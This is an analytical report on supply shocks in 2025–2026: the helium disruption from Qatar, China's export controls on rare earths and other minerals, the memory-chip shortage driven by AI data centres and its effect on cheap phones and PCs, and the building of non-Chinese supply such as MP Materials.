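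Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). That share is an upper limit on the supply lost, although it is often given as the actual loss. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) describes Qatari exports in October as severely curtailed, which is less than a complete stop. Iranian strikes had also damaged Qatar's gas infrastructure, so reopening the strait would not restore all of the supply at once.

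The big chipmaking countries relied heavily on Qatar for helium when its exports collapsed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. The study of Qatari gas disruptions gives lower figures for helium alone, about 69% for Taiwan and 65% for South Korea.

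Yet there is no sign that chip factories stopped. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November had not heard of any plant closing. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. SK Hynix said in March that it had enough helium in stock and a range of suppliers. Companies have reason to sound calm, and liquid helium keeps for only about six weeks in its shipping containers, so a statement from March is weak evidence about the autumn. Production figures are more convincing. TrendForce reports that TSMC shipped more wafers in the second quarter of 2026, when the strait was largely closed, than in the first.

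Chipmakers coped partly because they account for only perhaps a quarter of world helium demand. Even with all of Qatar's output gone, the remaining 70% of supply would be almost three times what they need. They can also outbid most other users, because helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. By July the United States, the world's largest producer, had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Taiwan's earlier import figures were a poor guide to where else it could buy helium, because they showed only its suppliers at the time.

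Other materials from the Gulf caused problems earlier in the supply chain. About half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the strait, according to the IEA. Refiners need sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur, to process copper, cobalt and rare earths. China curbed its sulphuric acid exports in May as sulphur ran short. The acid then became so expensive that it overtook energy as the largest processing cost for some minerals.

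Governments made the helium shortage worse in the same way. Russia restricted exports in April to protect its own supply, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). Taiwan's fabs could replace Qatari helium because American producers could still sell to them. If the United States had also stopped exporting helium, the fabs would have had far fewer alternative suppliers.

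## What happened when China restricted mineral exports?

China's export controls on metals have usually followed a dispute with another government, although the Chinese government gives other reasons for them. Russia, by contrast, restricted its helium exports in 2026 to protect its own supply.

### The 2010 dispute with Japan

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officials were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Newspapers called this an embargo, but the Chinese government denied imposing one. Japan released the captain on 24 September, and shipments seem to have resumed by late November.

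The episode became the standard example of a state using minerals as a weapon. The economists Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz, in *Revisiting the China–Japan Rare Earths Dispute of 2010* (2023), question whether an embargo took place. China had already cut its export quota for all countries in July, two months before the collision, leaving the 2010 total about 40% below 2009's. Some exporters may therefore have been short of quota by September. A shortage doesn't easily explain why so many Japanese importers reported trouble within weeks of the arrest, but an informal order to customs officers would leave little written evidence.

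Japanese factories probably did not run out of metal in the few days between the first reports and the captain's release. If an embargo influenced Japan's decision, it was probably because Japan feared a longer one.

The quotas had larger effects. Rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold, according to the IEA. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. China argued that it was conserving a limited resource and reducing pollution, but the WTO ruled against it in 2014, partly because the quotas favoured Chinese manufacturers over foreign ones. China dropped the quotas in 2015.

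### Gallium and germanium

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, and trade resumed in the autumn as China issued the first licences.

On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China went further and banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed them on. The same order brought stricter checks on graphite, according to *China suspends export controls*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

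Some Chinese antimony still reached the United States after the ban. Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped, although neither country mines much antimony. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would lower American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Such a loss would hurt some chipmakers but barely affect the wider economy.

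### How an export licence works

A Chinese exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce for permission to ship a "dual-use" item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. The application identifies the foreign buyer, the final user and the purpose, and the customer has to confirm these details. The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide. A general licence lets the exporter make repeated shipments without applying for each one.

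Forty-five working days is nine weeks, so a motor factory with four weeks of magnets in stock could stand idle for five weeks even if the ministry approved its supplier's application on the last permitted day. Officials can also approve one customer and delay another without announcing a policy change.

The applications also give China useful information about which foreign companies use which materials and for what. Even some carmakers lack this information about their own suppliers. Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect" therefore applies to magnets too, though China gets the information from paperwork rather than a network.

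### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began to require export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covered their compounds and magnets that contain them.

China's exports of all rare-earth magnets fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, of which only 46 tonnes went to the United States. May's total was roughly a quarter of the monthly average for 2025, when China exported 57,000 tonnes according to the IEA. Ford stopped an SUV plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan. By early June, China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of export-licence applications from European car-parts makers, according to their trade association.

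China then granted more licences, and total magnet exports recovered over the summer. They reached a record in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026) finds in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* that China sold magnets freely to most countries while limiting sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan. The January restrictions covered dual-use goods in general and followed a dispute over Japanese remarks about Taiwan.

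China shipped 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States in August 2026, 20% less than in July and 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) reports that June shipments of all rare earths and related products fell 49% from a year earlier for the United States and 44% for Japan. These broader figures are by weight, so they can change a great deal with sales of cheap lanthanum and cerium and are a poor measure of how much dysprosium the two countries are getting.

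In the spring of 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. Without export controls, traders would buy in China and sell in Europe until the gap had nearly closed.

Prices outside China are high even though China is exporting a record quantity of magnets. One likely reason is that most magnets contain little or no dysprosium or terbium, so total exports can rise while those two metals stay scarce. Foreign magnet makers also need the raw metals, and the IEA found that exports of these recovered only slowly after May 2025.

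The price gap gives manufacturers a reason to make magnets in China, as the old quotas did. Suppose dysprosium costs $250 a kilogram in China and $1,250 in Europe, and a kilogram of motor magnets contains 30 grams of it. The dysprosium in each kilogram of magnets would cost a Chinese manufacturer $7.50 and a European one $37.50.

### The October 2025 rules on foreign-made goods

China announced much broader controls on 9 October 2025. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that they covered superhard materials, lithium batteries, battery graphite, equipment for processing rare earths and five more rare earths, including holmium. According to the IEA, many magnet makers had been switching to holmium because China had restricted the alternatives in April.

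The most unusual measure was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025). From 1 December, it would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between two countries outside China. These goods included samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with dysprosium or terbium, and parts containing either kind of magnet. They also included sputtering targets, pieces of metal that chipmakers use to coat wafers with thin films.

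A foreign-made product on the list would need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For example, a German factory selling a $1,000 motor to a customer in Mexico would need a licence if the motor contained $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or about four grams of the oxide at 2025 prices. Goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology would need a licence too. Each seller would have to declare the Chinese content to the next buyer, so that the obligation followed the material.

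The ministry said it would generally refuse licences for military users and for companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. It would decide case by case on supplies for AI research with potential military uses, and on supplies for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment for both.

These terms closely resemble American ones, as Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) points out. The American "de minimis" rule covers foreign-made goods if their controlled American content exceeds a set share, usually 25%. China's threshold was 250 times lower. The American foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, and the United States has used it to limit China's supply of chips. The ownership test also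 had an American model, the "affiliates rule" introduced ten days earlier, on 29 September, which covered Nexperia.

Chinese inspectors cannot check a German motor factory's records. But the ministry could refuse to license more magnet exports to a company that ignored the rule, and most motor makers have no other large supplier. American rules work abroad for much the same reason, since a chipmaker that breaks them risks losing access to American machines and software.

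### The truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year. It had already begun to require licences for some exports under those rules, but the part covering foreign-made goods never took effect. In exchange, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and cut a tariff on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

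China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, initially until 27 November 2026. According to the American account of the deal, quoted in Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls certain critical minerals related items*, China would issue general licences for those metals, rare earths and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

The suspension did not cover the April 2025 licence requirement. That requirement was still in force in December 2026, according to a news blog post, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). American companies continued to have trouble. In October 2026, Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* reported that Chinese restrictions had disrupted both military and commercial supplies.

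The truce also left both governments free to take new measures. On 8 June 2026 the American defence department added 80 Chinese companies and 188 of their affiliates to its list of "Chinese military companies". China responded on 22 June by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American firms. Eight make military equipment or related technology, and the other two are MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet business. In *China Hits Back*, the Chinese market-data firm SMM expects little effect on China's magnet exports but higher costs for the two rare-earth companies, which could lose Chinese processing chemicals and technical help. SMM sympathises with Beijing, so its forecast of American delays should be treated with some caution, but the choice of targets supports its view that China wanted to slow potential competitors.

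In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to extend the truce by two months while they explored a larger deal, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China formally extended its suspension of the October rules on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the American pause on the affiliates rule now also ends on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

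### Beijing's reasons

The Chinese government says its controls protect national security and meet international obligations, such as preventing the spread of weapons. According to Mayer Brown, its spokesman also justified the October rules by saying that materials were reaching users China had not approved and that the United States had just expanded its own controls to affiliates. The ministry called the June 2026 listings a countermeasure against American abuse of export controls.

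China's security argument has some substance, but retaliation and bargaining explain the timing of its export controls better. Missiles and fighter jets need samarium-cobalt magnets, which work at high temperatures, and other countries also refuse to supply their rivals' armed forces. But dysprosium was just as useful in missiles before Trump's tariffs as after them, and a government worried only about weapons would have little reason to suspend its rules in a trade deal. The same criticism applies to the United States, which justified its affiliates rule on security grounds and then suspended it in the same deal.

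### Where does the figure of $6.5 trillion come from?

The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China would be at risk if China fully enforced the October rules and granted no licences. Newspapers and politicians often repeat this figure as if it were the expected cost of an embargo.

The agency started with the quantity of rare-earth magnets that manufacturers outside China use in 24 types of product, such as cars, laptops and wind turbines. It divided each quantity by the amount of magnet in one unit, which gave the number of units, and multiplied that by the price:

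value at risk = sum over all products of (magnets used / magnets per unit) × price per unit

China's magnet exports in 2025 would have been enough for about 61 million conventional cars, or roughly 1,070 cars per tonne. At $30,000 per car, a tonne of magnets that goes into cars adds about $32 million to the estimate, although the magnets themselves cost a tiny fraction of that. Cars account for more than $3 trillion of the total. Cars, portable electronics, aircraft, trucks and trains together make up almost 85% of it, and data centre servers contribute over $350 billion.

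The result measures how much production depends on these magnets, and a real loss could be far smaller. The calculation assumes that manufacturers sell none of the affected products for a year. In practice, some would have stocks or find other magnets, and China would probably approve many licences, as it did in 2025. The IEA also counted all neodymium and samarium-cobalt magnets, while the notice covered only certain magnets. Many small magnets in phones and speakers stay cool enough not to need dysprosium or terbium, so a strict reading of the notice would exclude them.

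The comparison with GDP is also misleading. The IEA equates the $6.5 trillion to almost 10% of GDP outside China, but that GDP is close to $100 trillion, so the share is about 7%. Even 7% overstates the lost income, because GDP includes only the value that producers in a country add, while the price of a car also includes steel, glass and other parts that the country may have imported.

The figure could also be too low because it leaves out services that depend on the products, such as cloud computing on servers that nobody could replace. The IEA thinks a long disruption could cost several times the direct losses. That seems possible if a complete cutoff lasted for years, but the 2025 controls were far more limited. They stopped a few assembly lines for days or weeks and had no clear effect on any large economy's output.

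### Did China's leverage fade after 2010?

The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes argue in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (2021) that China got little lasting leverage from the 2010 restrictions because markets adjusted. Oil refiners used less lanthanum in their catalysts, magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, and Chinese smugglers evaded the quotas. Prices began to fall in the second half of 2011. In 2012 China exported only about half of what its quota allowed, so the quota was no longer limiting sales.

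Japan's government helped companies use less of the rare earths, and the IEA reports that Japanese demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level. Companies elsewhere also looked for ways to use less. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) measured how heavily each industry depends on rare earths, both directly and through its suppliers. They used a language model to sort rare-earth patents and compared industries before and after the restrictions. They found that innovation surged around the world, industries learned to make more from the same amount of rare earths, and exports grew in the industries that used them most.

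The restrictions may therefore have helped the foreign manufacturers they hurt at first. It is hard to know how much of the growth they caused, because demand for wind turbines and electric cars was rising quickly in the same years and also encouraged research on magnets. But Alfaro and colleagues also use data on which elements can chemically replace one another, which helps connect the new patents to the shortage.

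If Evenett and Fritz are right that there was no embargo in 2010, the episode shows how markets cope with a quota and rising prices, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with a complete cutoff of one country. Later events also showed a limit to Gholz and Hughes's argument. Falling prices ended the crisis, but they also bankrupted Molycorp. China's share of magnet production kept growing, and buyers remained dependent on China even after its leverage faded.

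The events of 2025 partly repeat this pattern. Exports dropped, a few factories stopped, China granted licences, and magnet makers began trying other metals. But China has made some of the old ways around its restrictions harder to use. In 2025 it began tracking all movements of rare earths inside the country, which makes smuggling harder. It restricted mostly heavy rare earths, which have fewer other sources, and when magnet makers turned to holmium it tried to restrict that too. It has also tripled the number of mineral tariff codes under its export controls since 2023, according to the IEA.

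China also got more in return this time than in 2010, when Japan released a fishing captain, perhaps for other reasons. In 2025 the United States suspended an export rule that affected thousands of Chinese companies, while China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. The deal also covered tariffs and Chinese purchases of American soybeans, so nobody can say exactly how much the rare earth restrictions contributed to the American concession. But the United States made that concession within a month of China's October rules, much faster than any manufacturer could redesign a motor or any investor could build a refinery.

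## Do AI data centres take chips away from ordinary products?

Phone makers began to run short of memory in late 2025 because cloud companies were buying more of it for AI, and memory makers could not expand fast enough to supply everyone. The shortage arose without any export ban or factory fire.

The shortage mainly affects DRAM, the fast working memory in phones, computers and servers. Flash memory, which stores files, has also become much more expensive. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). They are also the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM, so every wafer they use for HBM is unavailable for laptop memory. Washing machines are largely unaffected because their microcontrollers have a small built-in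 memory.

### How much ordinary memory does HBM displace?

HBM uses more silicon per bit than ordinary memory because the holes through each die take up space and some finished stacks fail. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, then its newest generation, used about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. DDR5 is the current standard memory for PCs and servers.

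Suppose the makers move a share s of their wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, which needs r times as many wafers per bit. Total output, as a fraction of what it was before, is then

bits = (1 − s) + s / r

Suppose memory makers move 10% of their wafers from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Total output, measured in gigabytes, is then 0.90 + 0.033, or about 0.93 of what it was. That is a 7% fall in total output, while output of ordinary memory falls by 10%. At the same ratio, the 192 gigabytes of HBM in one Nvidia B200 take as much wafer area as 576 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 36 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

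Demand for DDR5 also helped start the shortage. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports TrendForce's account that buyers still had more bargaining power in May 2025, when Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 supply. Early HBM prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025. The market turned in the third quarter, when cloud companies began to stock up on DDR5. AI data centres need DDR5 as well as HBM because their servers also contain conventional processors.

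### How far have prices risen?

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, and anyone who needs more memory buys it on the spot market at the day's price. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, quotes figures from Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, so their total cost rose from about $70 to $384. Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, said spot prices were 30–50% higher than contract prices.

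DRAM prices rose fastest early on. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). It forecast a rise of 90–95% for the next quarter in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). It forecasts a rise of 10–15% for the last quarter of 2026.

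TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that DRAM revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. The world's memory supply had grown slightly, but data centres were taking more than the increase.

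These prices have changed what memory makers prefer to produce. In October 2025, TrendForce predicted in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in 2026. At $48 a chip, DDR5 costs $3 per gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM3E's successor, HBM4, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If HBM4 also needs three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, it would have to sell for $9 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer, before counting the cost of stacking. Memory makers therefore have good reason to move some wafers back to ordinary memory, unless contracts prevent it or they fear losing Nvidia as a customer. This would not help phone makers much if cloud companies bought the extra DDR5 too.

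### Who gets memory when it is short?

Cloud companies secured much of their supply through long contracts. Several American ones have multi-year agreements that limit chipmakers' price increases, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). IDC estimates that supply agreements and fixed AI orders now take up about half of available DRAM and flash capacity, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*. If those contracts are honoured in full, other buyers bear the whole of any shortage, so a 10% shortfall in total supply leaves them with about 20% less than they want.

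A buyer can also pay in advance. The money helps the memory maker build a fab and reassures it that the customer will still want the memory when the fab opens. Memory makers value that assurance because they have often built too much capacity. A cloud company with billions in cash can pay in advance far more easily than a manufacturer of $150 phones.

Cloud companies can also pay more for chips. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the largest ones will increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% to 68%. These figures imply that their spending on everything else, including buildings and processors, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That seems unlikely during a building boom, so the 68% may be too high.

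A buyer's access to chips depends on its size as well as its industry. At the end of 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) found that the leading phone and PC brands and the cloud giants had steady stocks, while module companies and some server makers were running short. A contract does not always protect a smaller buyer. "We have contracts but can't get enough volume," Chen said, so Team Group has to buy the rest on the spot market.

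Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026. There is no other sign that total output is about to fall that far, so Han's sources may be describing the supply left for customers without large contracts.

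### Why cheap phones suffer most

Gallium or a diode makes up so little of a product's cost that a price rise hardly matters, but memory is a large part of the cost of a cheap phone. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) reports that memory costs had risen by nearly 300% in a year and had reached more than 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones. If the other parts cost the same as before, memory used to be about a third of the total, and the parts for such a phone now cost almost twice as much. For an expensive phone in which memory was 10% of the cost of parts, the same rise would increase the total by about 30%.

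Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). This drop of about 353 million is larger than the 314 million fall expected in the whole market, partly because some phones that used to cost $180 will cost $220 and be counted in a higher price band.

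IDC has revised its forecasts for total smartphone shipments many times. In November 2025 it expected shipments to fall by 0.9% in 2026 (Developing Telecoms, *IDC: Global smartphone shipments to fall 13% in 2026*, 2026). By August 2026 it expected them to fall by 16.7% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026).

| Date of IDC's forecast | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 |
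|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% |

The milder December figure for 2026 probably includes some phones that manufacturers would otherwise have made in 2027. In October, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that some manufacturers had raised their production plans because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. IDC now expects 953 million phones in 2027, about 75 for every 100 in 2025. Counterpoint Research expects 81 for every 100 in 2027 and only 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

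The shortage has also hurt companies that make other phone parts. Wang (2026) forecasts in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* that shipments of phone processors will fall by nearly 20% in 2026. If a phone maker cannot get or afford the memory for a phone, it doesn't need a processor for that phone either. Barrot and Sauvagnat found the same effect after natural disasters: when one of a company's suppliers was damaged, its other suppliers lost business too.

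Poorer countries lose the most, because they buy most of the cheap phones. In May, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) forecast that shipments would fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa and by 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, but by only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones sold for more than $800. IDC blamed the decline on both the shortage and the war with Iran, which had made oil and transport more expensive.

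Apple's phone shipments grew by 14.9% in the year to the second quarter and Samsung's by 8.1%, while those of Xiaomi, which sells many cheap phones, fell by 26.4%. According to IDC, Apple and Samsung did better because they secured memory early and because memory is a smaller part of their phones' cost. But Huawei's shipments grew faster still, by 19.9%, partly because it kept its prices steady in China while its competitors raised theirs.

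### PCs, cars and small manufacturers

PC shipments are expected to fall too. *IDC cuts 2026 PC forecast as memory shortages bite* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in late 2025 IDC forecast a 2.4% fall in shipments for 2026, then raised that to 11.3% in March. IDC now expects shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and by another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. As with phones, the cheapest models are the most affected.

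Shop prices may not have caught up with contract prices for memory chips yet. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives an average American price of about $675 for a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit. The sixteen chips in it would cost $768 at September's contract price, so shops are probably still selling memory that was bought for less. The 16-gigabyte laptops on sale for under $500 this holiday season may also contain memory bought for less, and IDC thinks they could be the last at that price.

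There is less evidence of harm to carmakers. In August 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* described cars only as "potentially next" for price rises. At the September price, 16 gigabytes of memory would cost about $384, just over 1% of the price of a $30,000 car, so carmakers can outbid makers of cheap phones. The greater danger is that they cannot get the particular chips they have approved. Cars often use older types of memory, which the three big memory makers are phasing out as they move to newer processes. Smaller Taiwanese companies are filling the gap, and Evertiq reports that revenue rose by 60% at Nanya and 49% at Winbond in a single quarter.

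Small electronics companies have trouble getting memory at any price. Fairphone, a Dutch maker of repairable phones, says memory can account for almost 60% of the cost of parts in a phone that sells for around $400, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. Small manufacturers are redesigning products and ordering months ahead. Some have to test the chips they receive for fakes, which are more likely when a company buys from unfamiliar dealers.

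### Will new factories end the shortage?

The memory chip market has always gone through booms and busts. High prices lead all the makers to build factories at once, the factories open together a few years later, and prices collapse. As recently as 2023, the makers were losing billions of dollars and cutting production. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and points out that earlier booms ended when new supply arrived.

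Price forecasts mostly fit this pattern. TrendForce expects quarterly increases to shrink to 0–5% in the second half of 2027, and Pritchard reports that TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028. Until then, prices will still rise from a very high level. TrendForce's four quarterly ranges for 2027 compound to an increase of 8–31% over the year.

IDC believes the change is permanent, at least for the cheapest products. In February, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical". Manufacturers shipped more than 170 million of them in 2025. IDC also expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that analysts expect no rebound in PC sales even if demand for AI cools.

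Memory makers predict a long shortage. Samsung's finance chief expects supply to stay tight through 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the shortage to last until 2030. They know their own order books best, but they also gain if customers believe them, because a buyer who fears years of scarcity will sign a longer contract at a higher price. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to such contracts. Chen, whose company had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, expects no balance before the second half of 2028. IDC, which doesn't sell memory, gives the same date for the first relief, so that date is more believable than 2030.

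The case for an ordinary cycle is stronger for prices. DDR5 now earns so much per wafer that memory makers have a strong incentive to produce more of it, and a phone maker will bring back a $90 model if memory becomes cheap enough to make it profitable. IDC's claim that this will never happen deserves little weight, because its forecast for 2027 went from 1.9% growth to a 12.6% fall in ten months. The main uncertainty is whether demand from AI will keep growing faster than new fabs can supply it, which could make the boom last longer than earlier ones.

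The change in who gets served first is more likely to last. Cloud companies have multi-year contracts and can pay prices that would end production of a cheap phone. Their priority will hardly matter while memory is plentiful, but in the next shortage the makers of cheap phones will probably be served last again. In the 2021 shortage, carmakers had to wait while electronics companies took the chips.

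## How quickly can other suppliers be built?

New memory factories should begin to ease the shortage in about 2028. Their owners already make memory, so they know how to run the plants and have customers waiting. A newcomer to rare-earth magnets or lithography has neither advantage and often needs years to go from a first working product to large-scale production.

### Rare earths from mine to magnet

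If companies outside China complete every project they have announced, they could mine about 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, according to the IEA. They could refine less than 40,000 tonnes, mainly in Malaysia and the United States, and turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets. Rare earths make up about 30% of a magnet's weight, so 18,000 tonnes would make at most 60,000 tonnes of magnets, roughly what China exported in 2025. But the IEA expects demand outside China to grow by half by 2035. Existing mines and plants, even with their planned expansions, would meet about 50% of that demand in mining, 25% in refining and well below 20% in magnets.

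The stages after mining lag partly because a new mine can make money without a refinery nearby, by selling its ore to Chinese refiners. Until 2022 MP Materials, the owner of Mountain Pass, earned more than 95% of its revenue this way. A magnet maker outside China, by contrast, needs metal that only a few plants produce and machines that hardly anyone outside China makes. It also has to persuade each customer to test its magnets.

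On its planned schedule, MP will have taken about nine years to get from ore to a magnet it can sell. Mountain Pass reopened in 2017, and the company made its first magnets on commercial equipment in Texas in late 2025. Griffin (2026) reports in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that MP planned to start shipping approved magnets to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026 and expected larger volumes from the second half of 2027.

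The IEA estimates that meeting all the demand outside China from non-Chinese plants would take about $60 billion of public and private investment over a decade, nearly half of it for refining and about a third for magnets. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025 alone, but that total includes minerals such as copper and lithium, so the two figures are not comparable. The IEA finds that governments have paid out considerably less than they have committed, though its overview gives no total for the payments. Companies' investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

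### A guaranteed price for MP Materials

In July 2025, three months after China introduced its rare-earth licences, the American defence department agreed to support MP Materials. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) describes the terms. The department would invest $400 million in the company and lend it $150 million to separate heavy rare earths. It would also buy 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years and guarantee a price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr). In 2024 MP received an average of $51 a kilogram, about what it cost to produce the oxide.

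The government's investment and loan seem to have arrived quickly. MP Materials (2026) reported raising $550 million in 2025 from preferred stock, a warrant and new debt, which equals the investment and loan combined.

The price guarantee is a contract for difference. When the market price P is below the guaranteed price, the government pays the gap:

payment per kilogram = $110 − P

At the average 2025 price of $69 a kilogram, the government would pay MP $41 a kilogram. MP recorded $51.0 million under the guarantee in the last quarter of 2025, enough for about 1,240 tonnes at that rate, but it sold only 562 tonnes. The guarantee also covers NdPr that MP produces and stores, including NdPr still in concentrate, and MP had stopped selling concentrate to China.

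The cost to the government has since fallen because the market price has risen. MP Materials (2026) recorded $42.3 million from the guarantee in the first quarter of 2026. Griffin reports that for the last quarter MP expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes at around $100 a kilogram and to receive roughly $8 a kilogram from the government, about $8 million in total. But if MP expanded to 6,500 tonnes a year, as Kannan and colleagues think it could, and the price fell back to $51 a kilogram, the guarantee would cost about $380 million a year. The government gets some money back when MP's annual operating profit (before interest, tax and depreciation) exceeds $140 million. It takes all of the profit between $140 million and $170 million, and half of anything above that.

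A guarantee like this might have saved Molycorp, the mine's previous owner, when prices collapsed. Grants alone offer less protection. Kannan and colleagues cite a cobalt mine in Idaho that suspended operations because of low prices despite a defence department grant. MP's output of NdPr rose by 41% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026) reports that the company unexpectedly made money. It is too early to credit the guarantee with much of this. MP was already expanding its separation plant in 2023, and at a price of $100 a kilogram it would have covered its costs without help.

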